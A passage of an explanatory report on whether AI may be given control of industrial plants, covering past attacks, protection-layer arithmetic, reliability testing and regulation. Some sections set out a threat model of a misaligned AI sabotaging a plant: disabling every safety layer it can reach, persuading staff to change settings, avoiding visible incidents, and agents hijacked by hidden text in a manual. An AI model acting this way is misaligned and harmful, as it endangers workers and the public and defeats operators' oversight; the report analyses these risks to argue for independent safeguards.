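Counting from 1959 exaggerates the lag, because the computer at Port Arthur had no network for an intruder to use. Most plants that became reachable from outside did so in the 1990s or later, so a fairer estimate is 10 to 20 years for the first standards and grid rules and up to 30 for pipelines. Counting only to the date a standard or rule was published can understate the lag, because a company may take years to comply and can often keep its old equipment in the meantime.

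Security rules did not always follow from attacks. American grid operators adopted a temporary security standard in 2003, before any of the large attacks on industry. The law that made grid standards binding followed an accidental blackout in 2003. The attacks in Iran, Ukraine and Saudi Arabia led to warnings and inquiries in other countries but few immediate obligations. The quickest response followed the Colonial attack, which did not reach the pipeline's controls but caused petrol shortages for American drivers. Officials seem to have reacted more to disruption at home than to technical danger.

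Narayanan and Kapoor are optimistic about this sort of response. Their example is the "flash crash" of May 2010, when share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes, probably in part because of automated trading. Regulators then introduced new automatic pauses in trading. The pipeline directives show that a government can act equally quickly with industrial equipment. But both responses came after the event, so they support a policy of waiting only if people can recover from the first serious accident.

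### Attack and defence with AI

By late 2026, attackers were using AI agents too. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) reports that on 24 November the UK's National Cyber Security Centre said such attacks, on computer systems of all kinds, had risen markedly since September. The agency described them as faster, cheaper and more persistent than before but not novel, and said that good security practice would stop nearly all of those it had seen. Newsweek's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks* (2026) reports that on 5 December the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October. Neither warning shows that an AI has damaged a plant, but Townsend reports that in Booz Allen's isolated laboratory, AI models worked around obstacles and met every objective they were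 given.

Faster attacks strengthen the case for a defence that doesn't wait for a person. A small waterworks may have nobody on the night shift who can recognise an intrusion, let alone stop one within minutes. An owner who would never let AI adjust the process to save energy might let it disconnect or restart equipment to keep an intruder out. Those actions change the state of the equipment, so the AI has write access even if the owner thinks of it as security software.

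The defence system that Pogorelec describes shows what such permission could involve. Researchers at the KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm built a software replica of a plant with three supervisory computers and two water tanks, and attacked it repeatedly. Every 30 seconds, the defence system can do nothing, reset one of the computers or tank processes, or reset everything. A reset restarts the machine, gives it new credentials and changes its network address. It may also interrupt the process.

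The best version keeps 500 running guesses about how far the intruder has got. It performed almost as well as a system that could see the whole network. But to update its guesses, it needs a description of how the attacker behaves, which a real plant wouldn't have. The researchers collected 40,000 measurements and estimated that a full model of the traffic would need about 100 million, which would take 95 years to collect at one every 30 seconds. They didn't test other networks or kinds of attack, and they left operational safety to future work.

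False alarms could be a bigger problem than missed attacks. Suppose a plant expects one serious intrusion every ten years, at a cost of $5m, and each unnecessary reset costs $20,000 in lost production. A perfect defence would save $500,000 a year, the cost of 25 unnecessary resets. A system that decides every 30 seconds whether to reset equipment makes about 1.05 million decisions a year, so it would break even at one false alarm in roughly 42,000 decisions. At one in 10,000, it would cause 105 unnecessary resets a year, costing about four times what it saved. An attacker who learned what triggers a reset could also use the defence to stop the plant.

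An owner could give the AI much less access and still get part of the benefit by letting it cut the link between the office and the plant while the process keeps running. This causes little disruption only if the plant can work without its office computers. Colonial's shutdown suggests that some firms can't do this, or at least aren't confident that they can.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

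The history of industrial computers supports the claim that firms adopt useful technology before they know how to protect it, even when they aren't reckless. Each connection saved somebody time or money, the danger was hard to see, and the equipment stayed in use after its designers' assumptions had stopped being true. An owner who connects an AI platform to a cloud service and a control system could make the same mistake, even if each step seems sensible.

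This history also supports the sceptics in several ways. Early computers adjusted set points and left the valves to ordinary controllers, and staff in some mills ignored the computers. International Paper tried its paired computers where a failure would do little harm before it built a mill that depended on them. Its boiler safety system stayed independent, and at the Saudi plant the safety controllers shut the process down even though the attack targeted them. None of the five attacks killed anyone, and together they did far less harm than the gas leak at Bhopal, which did not involve hacking.

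The attacks of 2000 to 2021 did limited damage, but few groups wanted to destroy industrial equipment, and those that did had to spend months learning about a particular plant. If AI can supply that knowledge in minutes, as the Booz Allen test suggests, those attacks are a poor guide to what less skilled attackers could do now. However, regulators have started earlier this time. CISA and its partners published their guidance on AI in operational technology in 2025, when no plant was publicly known to have given a general-purpose agent lasting write access.

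The comparison holds well for narrow learned controllers. They are programs with one job, and the main security question is whether an outsider can corrupt them. It also holds for a general-purpose agent that an attacker hijacks with a sentence hidden in a manual.

The comparison fails for a misaligned AI. An insecure controller can sit on an open network for twenty years and do no harm if nobody attacks it, which is largely why industry survived the long delay in securing its networks. An attack required an outsider with both a motive and access. An AI pursuing its own aims would already have a motive, and the plant's owner would have given it access. Authentication wouldn't help, because the AI's commands would carry valid credentials. A firewall between the plant and the internet wouldn't stop a model running inside the plant. The owner would need protections that don't depend on who sent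 a command, such as fixed limits on set points and a separate shutdown system.

Of the five cases, Maroochy most resembles an AI misusing its control of a plant, because the culprit had worked on the system and knew it, and the staff mistook his actions for faults. But he was one man at one utility, and his interference ended when the police caught him, whereas copies of the same AI model might be running hundreds of plants. A capable AI might also avoid the small, visible incidents that have usually prompted new rules, leaving people less to learn from before a large one.

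Recovery would depend on whether the equipment could be run by hand. The Ukrainian crews could restore the power because the substations still had manual switches and the companies still employed people who knew how to use them. The mill at Mansfield never had manual controls, so it would have had to repair its computers before it could make any paper.

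## How safety engineering decides what an AI may control

Engineers had methods for deciding how many protections a plant needs, such as fixed limits and separate shutdowns, long before anyone proposed using AI. They assume that the controller, human or machine, will sometimes fail. They list the hazards, estimate how often something could trigger each one, and check whether there are enough independent protections against it.

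### Counting layers of protection

In December 2005, a petrol tank overflowed at Buncefield, a fuel depot in England, and the vapour exploded. *Comparison of a single initiating event verses a multiple initiating event approach* (Chambers, 2020) calculates the risk at an imaginary tank of the same kind. Ships fill it 50 times a year. Workers open the valves to the wrong tank about once in 200 fillings, or 0.25 times a year (50 × 0.005).

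Three layers could then prevent an overflow: an alarm that prompts the control room to act, a worker outside who checks the level with a separate instrument, and an automatic trip that stops the flow. Chambers assumes that each fails one time in ten. The yearly rate of overflows from this cause is

0.25 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.00025

or one in 4,000 years. A large explosion also requires calm weather (3% of the time) and something to ignite the vapour (80%), which brings the rate down to 0.000006 a year.

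That is still too high. Chambers sets a target of one explosion in ten million years, because people outside the depot could die. Four other causes, such as a sticking gauge or a mistake in calculating the free space, add to the risk. Together, the five causes give about 0.000022 explosions a year, roughly 220 times the target, so the tank needs another layer of protection that fails no more than once in 220 times. Counting only the worst cause would allow that layer to fail once in 60 times.

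Multiplying the layers' failure probabilities is valid only if the layers fail independently. The alarm on this tank uses the same gauge that workers rely on to fill it, so a stuck gauge disables the alarm too. Chambers therefore doesn't count the alarm as protection when calculating the risk from a stuck gauge.

An AI can break independence in the same way. Suppose it takes over opening the valves, makes mistakes as often as the workers did, and can also change the settings of the alarm and the trip. If the fault that sends petrol to the wrong tank also disables both layers, only the worker outside is left:

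0.25 × 1 × 0.1 × 1 = 0.025

The tank now overflows once in 40 years instead of once in 4,000. The fault doesn't have to disable both layers every time to do harm. If it does so in a fraction β of cases, and otherwise the layers fail independently with probabilities p₁ and p₂, the chance that both fail is

β + (1 − β) · p₁ · p₂

With β at 5% and both probabilities at 0.1, this comes to about 6%, six times the 1% that simple multiplication gives. Replacing the trip with one that fails one time in 1,000 would lower it only to just over 5%. The owner would gain much more by removing the AI's access to one of the layers.

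These figures describe accidental faults. A misaligned AI trying to make the tank overflow would disable every layer it could reach, so β would be close to 1. The intruders at the Saudi petrochemical plant may have intended to do the same. An engineer can safely count only the layers that such an AI can't change or persuade someone to change.

### Where a learned controller fits

The extra layer that Chambers's tank needs would have to meet safety integrity level 2, which allows between one failure in 100 and one in 1,000 of the times the layer is needed. For equipment that works continuously, engineers count dangerous failures per hour instead.

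Ordinary controls don't need a safety integrity level. HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, advises engineers to assume at least one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours of ordinary control, or about one in 11 years, and to count such failures among the causes of accidents. It doesn't count ordinary controls as protection against accidents. This approach allows AI to be used for ordinary control. The narrow learned controllers at Yokkaichi and in Google's data centres could go into service without proof that they almost never fail, because other equipment could handle a failure.

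An unreliable AI can still use up the safety margin. If it makes dangerous mistakes ten times as often as the controller it replaces, the other layers of protection together have to be ten times less likely to fail to keep the plant equally safe. HSE's guidance from around 2000 treats a learning system in direct control of a process as "novel" and calls for a risk assessment.

### Why testing isn't enough

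Giving an AI the safety function itself is much harder to justify. Suppose an AI has to meet level 3 in continuous operation, with fewer than one dangerous failure in 10 million hours. If its true failure rate is λ, the chance that it runs for T hours without failing is e^(−λT). To be 95% confident that the rate is below λ, testers need that chance to be no more than 5%, so

T = ln 20 / λ ≈ 3 / λ

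For a failure rate λ of one per 10 million hours, the required time T is about 30 million hours, or 3,400 years for one unit. A single failure would raise the requirement to about 47 million hours. *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software* (Ladkin, 2015) lists the hours for each level.

| Safety integrity level | Failures allowed when rarely needed | Dangerous failures allowed in continuous use | Failure-free hours for 95% confidence | Years for one unit |
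|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 uses | 1 in 100,000 hours | 300,000 | 34 |
| 2 | 1 in 100 uses | 1 in 1 million hours | 3 million | 340 |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 uses | 1 in 10 million hours | 30 million | 3,400 |
| 4 | 1 in 10,000 uses | 1 in 100 million hours | 300 million | 34,000 |

The problem is older than AI and applies to any complex software. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* points out that IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, strongly recommends statistical testing at level 4 while accepting that such testing can hardly ever demonstrate reliability that high. Engineers can at least read conventional code and argue that it contains no dangerous fault, but a neural network has little that they can read.

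Measured error rates for general-purpose AI are also far above these limits. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 language models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs without steam in a picture. The best five answered 96 to 98% correctly on a single try. When they had to be right every time, over repeated tries and closely related versions of a question, they averaged 86%, ranging from about 80 to 92%. All five could solve every group of questions at least some of the time, so their failures came from inconsistency.

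Kelly and colleagues chose questions that at least one of five models had got wrong in four tries, so the error rates are higher than they would be on a random sample of easy questions. Nearly three-quarters of the wrong answers came from visual perception, where extra reasoning helped much less than it did with text. This weakness is a bigger problem for a robot that reads a gauge through a camera than for an agent that receives the reading as a number. The exam also doesn't measure how well narrow learned controllers perform.

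Still, the gap between AI's accuracy and the required reliability is very large. An AI that chooses a set point every five minutes makes about 105,000 choices a year. If it were right 99.99% of the time, it would make about ten mistakes a year. To meet level 3 on its own, it could make only one dangerous choice in about 120 million. Many mistakes would be harmless, but the AI would meet the standard only if nearly all of them were. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) makes a similar comparison for railways, where AI models typically aim for 80 to 99% accuracy. It gives this shortfall as one reason railways don't yet rely on AI for tasks such as detecting obstacles on the track.

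### Fleets, simulators and proofs

A thousand identical controllers could collect 30 million operating hours in about three and a half years. For such data to be persuasive, Ladkin requires that somebody detect every failure and that the software meet the same mix of inputs in future as it met in the past. One developer assured assessors that a program didn't depend on GPS signals, but it soon stopped working properly when the assessors switched on a GPS jammer. Years of records from places with good reception wouldn't have revealed that dependence.

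Operating hours are also weaker evidence when the controllers share the same conditions. If all thousand run in mild weather, they may succeed for the same reason and fail together in the first hard frost. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, found that treating such tests as independent can make reliability estimates extremely optimistic. According to *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), further success may not raise an assessor's confidence at all unless other evidence rules out that the tests keep repeating an easy case.

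A new version of the AI at least partly resets the count of operating hours. If a supplier replaces the model every six months, a thousand plants run each version for only about 4.4 million hours in total, enough for level 2 but not level 3. Reaching level 3 would take nearly 7,000 plants, all with the same inputs and no dangerous failures.

A plant owner could extend an AI's access in stages, following an argument about aircraft certification. An aircraft might make only a thousand test flights before certification, while the Airbus A320 family had made more than 62 million flights by the time of *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014). That paper argues that certifiers need enough confidence only for the first six months of service with a small fleet, because experience from those months then supports the next six with a larger fleet. But the argument starts from good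 reasons to think that the software has no faults, and there are few such reasons for a learned system.

Simulators can quickly produce millions of hours of testing, including emergencies that nobody would create in a real plant. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accept that cheap computing has made very long tests practical. The doubt is then whether the simulator is accurate and whether the program that checks the results judges them correctly. If the simulator leaves out the way a valve sticks, another million hours of testing won't show how the system handles that fault.

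Formal proof can cover every input to a piece of code, including combinations that no tester would think of. An engineer might prove that a program never sends the heated vessel a set point above 190 °C. That proof would not rule out a thermometer that reads 15 degrees low, or show that 190 °C was the right limit. Littlewood and Strigini also complain that nobody records how often a "proved" property later turns out to be false. Kelly and colleagues mention recent mathematical proofs that AI helped produce and computers then checked, so proofs about control code may become easier to produce. Proving that a large language model will behave safely is much harder, partly because nobody can write down exactly what safe behaviour is in every situation.

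### Putting a limiter around the AI

Engineers can avoid much of this difficulty by verifying a simpler device instead of the AI. A limiter, such as the fixed code in Joo and Kim's trial, is a small program or circuit that blocks commands outside set limits. HSE describes interlocks that block such commands from people and ordinary controllers. *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) proposes a monitor for cars that detects when an AI component has failed and puts the vehicle into a safe state. The argument for safety then depends on the monitor, which engineers can verify, so the AI itself can be complex.

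A limiter has to be more reliable if the AI often sends commands that it must block. HSE measures a protection by its failures per use only if it is needed no more than about once a year. Joo and Kim's check refused 25 of 61 commands, so it was needed constantly. If an AI sends dangerous commands every day, almost any failure of the limiter will let one through. A limiter that fails dangerously once in a million hours would then let dangerous commands reach the plant about once every 114 years, and the separate shutdown would have to protect the plant.

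The limiter also has to measure the right thing. HSE gives the example of a stirrer in a chemical reactor. If the blades fall off, a speed sensor on the shaft will still show the proper speed while the mixture heats up for lack of cooling. Measuring the force needed to turn the shaft would reveal that the blades are gone.

A limiter cannot make some equipment safe just by refusing commands. A furnace cools when its fuel stops, but some chemical reactions run out of control unless cooling and stirring continue. For these reactions, the protection has to keep pumps running, which requires electricity and water as well as a correct decision.

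### Whether the AI has to be better than a person

People make mistakes too, and the standards allow for it. HSE assumes that an operator will fail to take the correct action about one time in ten, or one in 100 with exceptionally good alarms, instructions and training. An AI doesn't have to be nearly perfect to do better than that, so its defenders can reasonably object to comparing it with a flawless operator.

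Chambers's tank shows what the comparison has to include. Suppose an AI opens the wrong valves only once in 2,000 fillings, ten times less often than the workers. If the same AI also answers the alarm, an engineer can't count that alarm as an independent layer when the AI itself made the mistake. The rate of overflows from this cause is

0.025 × 1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.00025

exactly what it was with people. The improvement in accuracy has paid for the loss of a layer. Now add a limiter with its own level sensor, which refuses to open the valve to a full tank and fails one time in ten. The rate drops to 0.000025, so the AI with a limiter is ten times safer than the operators it replaced.

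But the same limiter around the human operators would also reduce the rate to 0.000025. An owner who installs an AI and a limiter together may credit the AI with an improvement that came from the limiter. The owner might not have bought the limiter without the AI, though, and the limiter makes the plant safer whatever the reason for buying it.

A second person is also more useful than a second copy of the same AI. HSE warns that identical backup processors are extremely vulnerable to a common fault, and two copies of one AI model have a similar problem. Two people can make the same mistake, especially if they had the same training, but they won't share every weakness. People can also improvise when something unforeseen happens. Accident reports record operators' mistakes more reliably than the times when someone noticed an odd smell and prevented an accident. How well people stay alert once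 an AI does most of the work is a separate question.

### Standards for AI in safety functions

The main standards were written for conventional software, and work on adapting them to AI is unfinished. *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), published by the two main international standards organisations, ISO and IEC, covers three arrangements: an AI carries out part of a safety function, conventional equipment keeps an AI-controlled machine safe, or engineers use AI to design a safety function that contains no AI.

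The last arrangement is easy to overlook. A language model might write both the heated vessel's ordinary control program and its automatic shutdown program. The two programs run on separate computers, but if the model got the chemistry wrong, both may contain the same mistake. HSE recommends different technology, manufacturers or software where a plant relies on more than one electronic protection. By the same reasoning, an owner could have different people and tools write the two programs.

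The 2024 document gives guidance but imposes no requirements, as the certification company Nemko explains. A more detailed series, TS 22440, will build on it. The British standards body BSI says the series includes material on machine learning and on how security threats can affect safety. The volume of worked examples was still a draft when ISO/IEC closed a round of comments on 11 April 2026.

Carmakers have a specification for AI in road vehicles, ISO/PAS 8800. It works alongside one standard for faults in vehicle electronics and another for the limitations of sensors such as cameras and radar, according to *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025). Engineers begin with an argument for why the system will be safe and derive requirements from it before they collect data and train the model, as *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*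 (2026) describes. They also define the range of inputs the AI will receive, and add requirements when shortcomings appear in use. This approach suits a narrow controller with 50 sensor readings well, but the inputs to a general-purpose agent are harder to define because they include any sentence in any document it can open.

In December 2025, CISA and its partners noted that current AI standards mostly suit office computing. They advise owners of industrial plants to decide in advance how badly an AI may perform before the plant returns to its ordinary controls. They also advise owners to explain in their safety and incident-response procedures how staff can bypass or replace the AI.

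### Nuclear power as the strict case

Nuclear plants have some of the most demanding targets. Littlewood and Strigini report that the protection system at Sizewell B, a British power station, needed a failure probability of one in 10 million each time it was called on. For a later British reactor design, the target was one in a billion. Demonstrating that by testing alone would take 3 billion simulated emergencies without a failure, or 95 years at one a second.

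Such protection systems are unusually easy to test. They start from the same state each time, check a few measurements over a short period, and either shut the reactor down or don't. Ladkin uses them as an example of software to which the statistics can properly apply. The statistics are much less suited to a general-purpose agent that remembers last week's conversations. If even a simple protection system can't easily meet the target, nobody is likely to approve a language model for the job.

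In late 2024, Pacific Gas and Electric announced that it was installing a generative AI tool from the start-up Atomic Canyon at its Diablo Canyon plant in California. The tool helps staff search the plant's huge collection of technical documents, but it doesn't operate the reactor. It could still contribute to a mistake, for instance by missing the current version of a maintenance procedure, but staff can open the document and check.

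American rules have long allowed only licensed operators to use the controls that directly change a reactor's power. A plant can much more easily use AI to search records or sort maintenance reports, because those tasks leave the operators and the protection system in place. In a 2023 strategic plan, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission described levels of autonomy ranging from AI that gives people information to machines that make decisions without human intervention. The Commission was preparing for applications it might receive, and the plan didn't authorise anyone to run a reactor at the highest level.

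Designers of small reactors have a financial reason to want more autonomy. Suppose a reactor needs 25 people to cover every shift, each costing $200,000 a year. In a large plant that produces 8 million megawatt-hours a year, this staff adds about 60 cents to the cost of each megawatt-hour. In a very small plant that produces 40,000, it adds $125, which could easily make the electricity too expensive to sell.

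NuScale, an American company, won the regulator's acceptance for a control room in which three operators could run up to twelve small reactors. Westinghouse designed its eVinci microreactor to run largely by itself while people monitor it from elsewhere. Both designs rely on conventional automation and physics rather than a general-purpose AI agent. The nuclear reaction slows as the fuel gets hotter, and a small core can lose its leftover heat without pumps. A learned controller could later adjust the power to match demand, with those protections still in place. Sending commands from a distance would require a data link that an attacker, or an AI at the other end, might use.

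## What laws and official guidance allow

In the United States, only licensed operators may use the controls that change a nuclear reactor's power. Few industries have a rule like this. The owner of a chemical plant or waterworks who wants to give an AI write access to the control system will find plenty of advice and some conditions, but hardly any prohibitions.

| Instrument | Whom it binds | Access it affects | Applies from | Who enforces it |
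|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allied guidance on AI in operational technology | Nobody | All grades, with most caution about AI that acts on equipment | December 2025 | Nobody |
| US guide to zero trust | Nobody | Mainly writing set points and programming | April 2026 | Nobody |
| EU AI Act, infrastructure rules | Suppliers and users of AI safety components | Any grade, including advice | 2 December 2027 | National authorities |
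| EU Machinery Regulation | Mainly manufacturers | AI that controls a machine or its safety functions | 20 January 2027, with further AI rules by 2 August 2028 | National authorities |
| Montana's Right to Compute Act | Anyone using certain AI to control critical infrastructure | Control "in whole or in part" | 2025 | The Act names nobody |
| North American grid standards | Operators of large power stations and transmission lines | Mainly writing set points and programming | Already in force | The grid reliability body and the US energy regulator |
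| China's infrastructure security rules | Operators of designated critical networks | No particular grade | 2021 | Police and sector regulators |

### The allied guidance of December 2025

The most detailed advice is joint guidance published on 3 December 2025. CISA and ASD's ACSC, the Australian government's cyber security centre, wrote it with agencies from Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. BP and several security companies contributed. The guidance has four principles: understand AI, decide whether the plant needs it, set up governance and testing, and build in oversight and ways to fail safely.

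Under the first principle, owners should train staff to check an AI's output against other evidence, such as a separate sensor or their own senses, and to keep the skills they would need to work without it. This principle also includes the warning against letting language models make safety decisions. The agencies define safety as physical safety, so the warning clearly covers a model that decides whether to shut down the heated vessel. It is less clear whether the warning covers a model that picks set points between 170 and 190 °C to save steam. An engineer could call that a production decision, since the separate shutdown still acts at 210 °C. But if the model also has to determine whether the thermometer has drifted, it is making a safety decision.

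Under the second principle, owners first consider whether an established technology would do the job. The agencies' worked example is an AI that predicts generator failures 30 days ahead and cuts downtime by 25%, and it needs only to read data. The agencies also advise owners to ask vendors to disclose any AI built into their products, let owners switch it off, and report any sign that it can give bad advice or take inappropriate action. Contracts with these terms would help the many owners in the SANS survey who didn't know whether their AI could send commands.

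The agencies prefer one-way data links, which would let an AI in a distant data centre give advice but not control equipment. Most of the AI systems with write access in the SANS survey used a cloud connection, which is hard to reconcile with that preference. The preference does not affect an AI running on a computer inside the plant.

The third principle covers testing, which should begin on equipment built for testing, move to realistic systems outside production, and only then reach the live plant. Owners should also agree in advance on who is responsible for what, so that they, the AI developer and the equipment vendor don't blame each other after an accident.

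CISA and ASD's ACSC advise owners to limit AI's active control of equipment "without a human in the loop" because a problem can escalate before operators notice it. Their guidance also covers AI that updates control logic, which is programming-level access. In that case, they recommend using safety thresholds, readings from other sensors, or changes in the plant's state to trigger human involvement. They also recommend giving the AI its own identity in the logs so investigators can tell its actions from those of staff.

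Every process that uses AI should be able to return to "traditional automation or manual" operation. Either is enough, so a plant with no manual controls could follow this advice by keeping its old control program ready to run.

None of this is compulsory, and the document expressly describes every action in it as voluntary.

### The zero trust guide of April 2026

CISA's *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026), written with the US departments of War, Energy and State and the FBI, is also advice, mainly for government organisations, though any plant can use it. Zero trust means that defenders do not trust a user or device just because it is inside the network, and that they plan as if an intruder has got in.

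The guide is about intruders, but several of its measures would also restrict an AI agent. Permissions can apply to individual data points, so an AI's account could change the vessel's temperature set point but only read the alarm setting. The network should keep the ordinary controls separate from the safety system. Engineers, safety staff and operators should review every change before anyone makes it. Changing a critical system's program should require a second proof of identity. In existing plants this is commonly physical access, so an AI agent would need a person at the controller to reprogram it.

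CISA also recommends granting powerful permissions only when someone needs them and for a limited time. That would suit an agent that edits programs during maintenance, but it would work much less well for a controller that writes a new set point every five minutes, which would need almost permanent access. The guide also warns against buying equipment that relies on an air gap alone for security, which is a reason to be cautious about hoping, as Lee does, that an air gap would keep AI out.

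### Safety components under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 is binding and puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. According to Addleshaw Goddard's *EU AI Act draft Commission guidelines classification high risk AI systems*, the high-risk category for infrastructure covers AI intended as a safety component in critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Chemical plants aren't on this list, but an AI that was part of the heated vessel's pressure protection might still be high-risk, because pressure equipment is on the Act's separate list of regulated products.

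The supplier of a high-risk system must manage its risks, test and document it, keep logs, and design it so that a person can understand, override and stop it. The user must assign trained people to oversee it. Fines can reach €15m or 3% of worldwide turnover. A waterworks that turned a general-purpose agent into a safety component could take on the supplier's duties as well as the user's.

These duties don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The National Law Review confirms that the date for critical infrastructure, among other uses, moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products, such as pressure equipment, the date is now 2 August 2028.

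The Omnibus also rewrote the key definition of a "safety component". According to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, a system qualifies if its purpose is to prevent or reduce danger to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. Systems used solely for purposes such as optimisation, efficiency or automation don't count unless their failure would endanger health and safety.

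Suppose a waterworks buys an AI that adjusts the chlorine dose, and the supplier sells it as a way to save chemicals. Its purpose isn't safety, but a large enough error could make people ill, so it seems to qualify by the second route. Now suppose a separate device blocks any dangerous dose. The supplier could argue that the AI's failure no longer endangers anyone. The supplier could also cite the preamble to the original Act, which describes infrastructure safety components as protective systems that the infrastructure doesn't need in order to function. It could argue that the AI doesn't fit this description, because a waterworks can't function properly without something to set the dose.

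The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the law means. The law firm McCann FitzGerald, in its *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, reads the draft as a "narrow gateway" with several conditions, all of which a system has to meet.

According to Cuatrecasas' *Draft guidelines AI systems*, a system's classification depends on its intended purpose, so putting a person in charge doesn't change it. The Act's classification therefore doesn't follow the five grades of access. An AI that only advises staff about dangerous water pressure may be high-risk, while one with write access to the pumps may not be, if the only harm it can do is waste electricity.

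High-risk systems already on the market before the rules apply are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The exemption helps narrow learned controllers most, since a plant may run the same one for years. A general-purpose agent whose supplier keeps replacing the model is more likely to lose the exemption, though someone will have to decide which replacements are significant.

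National authorities enforce the rules. The European Commission's AI Office normally supervises an AI system when the same company makes both the system and the general-purpose model it is built on, but the European Union made an exception for critical infrastructure. An authority in a small country might therefore have to judge an agent built on one of the world's most advanced models.

### Machines and robots

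Robots in European factories will come under the EU's Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027. Intertek's *The EU Omnibus Carve-Out* stresses that this date has not moved. Under the regulation, machines with self-evolving behaviour must stay within a defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct them at all times. Software-based safety systems must record data about their decisions, and an outside body must assess machine-learning components that perform safety functions.

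A fixed robot arm can easily meet the first of these requirements. A general-purpose humanoid meets it less easily, because it is marketed on the supplier's ability to add tasks later. The manufacturer could define the task very broadly, but then the limit would restrict little.

Until this year, AI safety components in machinery were also due to come directly under the AI Act's high-risk duties. The Omnibus removed them from that direct coverage, and EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) now describes the Machinery Regulation as their primary framework. The Commission must add equivalent requirements that apply by 2 August 2028.

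The European Trade Union Confederation objects to the change in Social Europe's *Simpler AI rules must not mean weaker safety for Europe's workers*. It gives the hypothetical example of a forklift whose AI fails to recognise a person, so the emergency brake does not engage, and nobody can find out whether the sensors, the training data or the AI was at fault. The unions say the machinery industry lobbied for the change, and they fear that the new requirements will be weaker than the old ones. They also object to leaving workers without AI-specific safeguards until 2028.

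The objection about content is stronger than the one about timing. The duties for other regulated products start on the same day in August 2028, so machinery is not delayed relative to them, and the Machinery Regulation's existing rules on self-evolving machines cover part of the gap. But those rules don't replace the AI Act's duties on training data or quality management, and nobody knows yet how fully the Commission will carry those duties over. The forklift's brake would still count as a safety component under the present definition, because it is meant to prevent injury. The unions worry that lawmakers could narrow the definition further.

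### Montana's law

Montana's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) is a rare American statute that deals directly with AI control of infrastructure. Anyone who uses a "critical artificial intelligence system" to control an infrastructure facility, in whole or in part, must write a reasonable risk management policy that considers a recognised framework, such as the one from NIST. A plan prepared under federal requirements also meets this obligation.

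The user has to write the policy "after deploying the system", so the AI may already be running the plant by then. The Act sets no deadline or penalty and names no enforcer.

It may also apply to very few systems. An AI counts as critical only if it makes, or is a substantial factor in making, a "consequential decision", and the Act doesn't define that phrase. Colorado's 2024 AI law used it for decisions about matters such as jobs, loans and housing. If a Montana court adopted that meaning, a decision to move a valve wouldn't count. Montana Code Annotated's *Definitions* (2025) also excludes chatbots that make recommendations under a policy against unlawful content, and systems intended for a "narrow procedural task", which might include a controller like the one at Yokkaichi.

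An earlier version of Montana's bill was much stricter. It would have required users to be able to disable the AI's control and return to human control "within a reasonable amount of time", and to test a policy that included a fallback for running the facility without the AI. According to MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom*, legislators removed the shutdown requirement before passing the bill.

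The rest of the Act restricts government. State and local bodies may limit the lawful use of computing only where the limit is demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. The Act lists requiring a risk policy for AI-controlled infrastructure as one such interest. A city that went further and banned AI from a privately owned waterworks could expect a legal challenge.

State laws aimed at AI developers don't regulate which plants may connect AI models. California's 2025 law on frontier AI, for instance, requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents.

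### The electricity grid

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes binding standards for the large power stations and transmission lines of the United States and much of Canada. US penalties for violations can exceed $1m a day. The standards require certified people in the main control rooms, but they don't require a person to approve every command. Ordinary software already sends power stations new output targets every few seconds.

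NERC has also published a white paper on AI in real-time operations. According to the American Public Power Association's summary, it discusses AI in the context of an increasingly complex power system. A white paper can shape later standards but doesn't bind anyone. ERCOT, the company that runs most of the Texas grid, presents AI as an adviser. Its *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) describes machine learning that gives operators forecasts and recommendations to help them make decisions faster.

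HSI's *AI in the Control Room*, a vendor's blog post, says that NERC's security standards were not written for AI that learns by itself or is updated often. This is plausible, because the standards require utilities to authorise and record changes to the software on important grid computers. A utility can do that for a controller it updates once a year, but if a model changes with every day's data, somebody has to decide whether each new version needs authorisation.

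The International Society of Automation (2025), a professional body for engineers, wants regulators to have "bright-line criteria" for acceptable uses of AI in industrial control. It separates generative AI from classical machine learning, a distinction that the dispute over access should also make. Such criteria would give a utility more guidance than a general duty to be careful, though a model that combines both kinds of AI would be hard to classify.

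### China

China's published rules say little about how much access an industrial AI may have. Its 2023 measures on generative AI exempt organisations that use the technology without offering it to the public, so they do not cover an agent working inside a factory. The 2021 regulations on critical information infrastructure cover sectors such as energy, water and transport. Operators must test their security every year, and purchases that may affect national security must be reviewed. An amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, provides for state support for AI and closer monitoring of its risks.

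An official could use the security review to keep a foreign model out of a power station, but none of these texts requires a person to approve a domestic model's commands. The targets for industrial agents are more specific than the limits on them. The real limits may be stricter than the published rules, because ministries can give state-owned plants unpublished instructions.

### Conditions rather than bans

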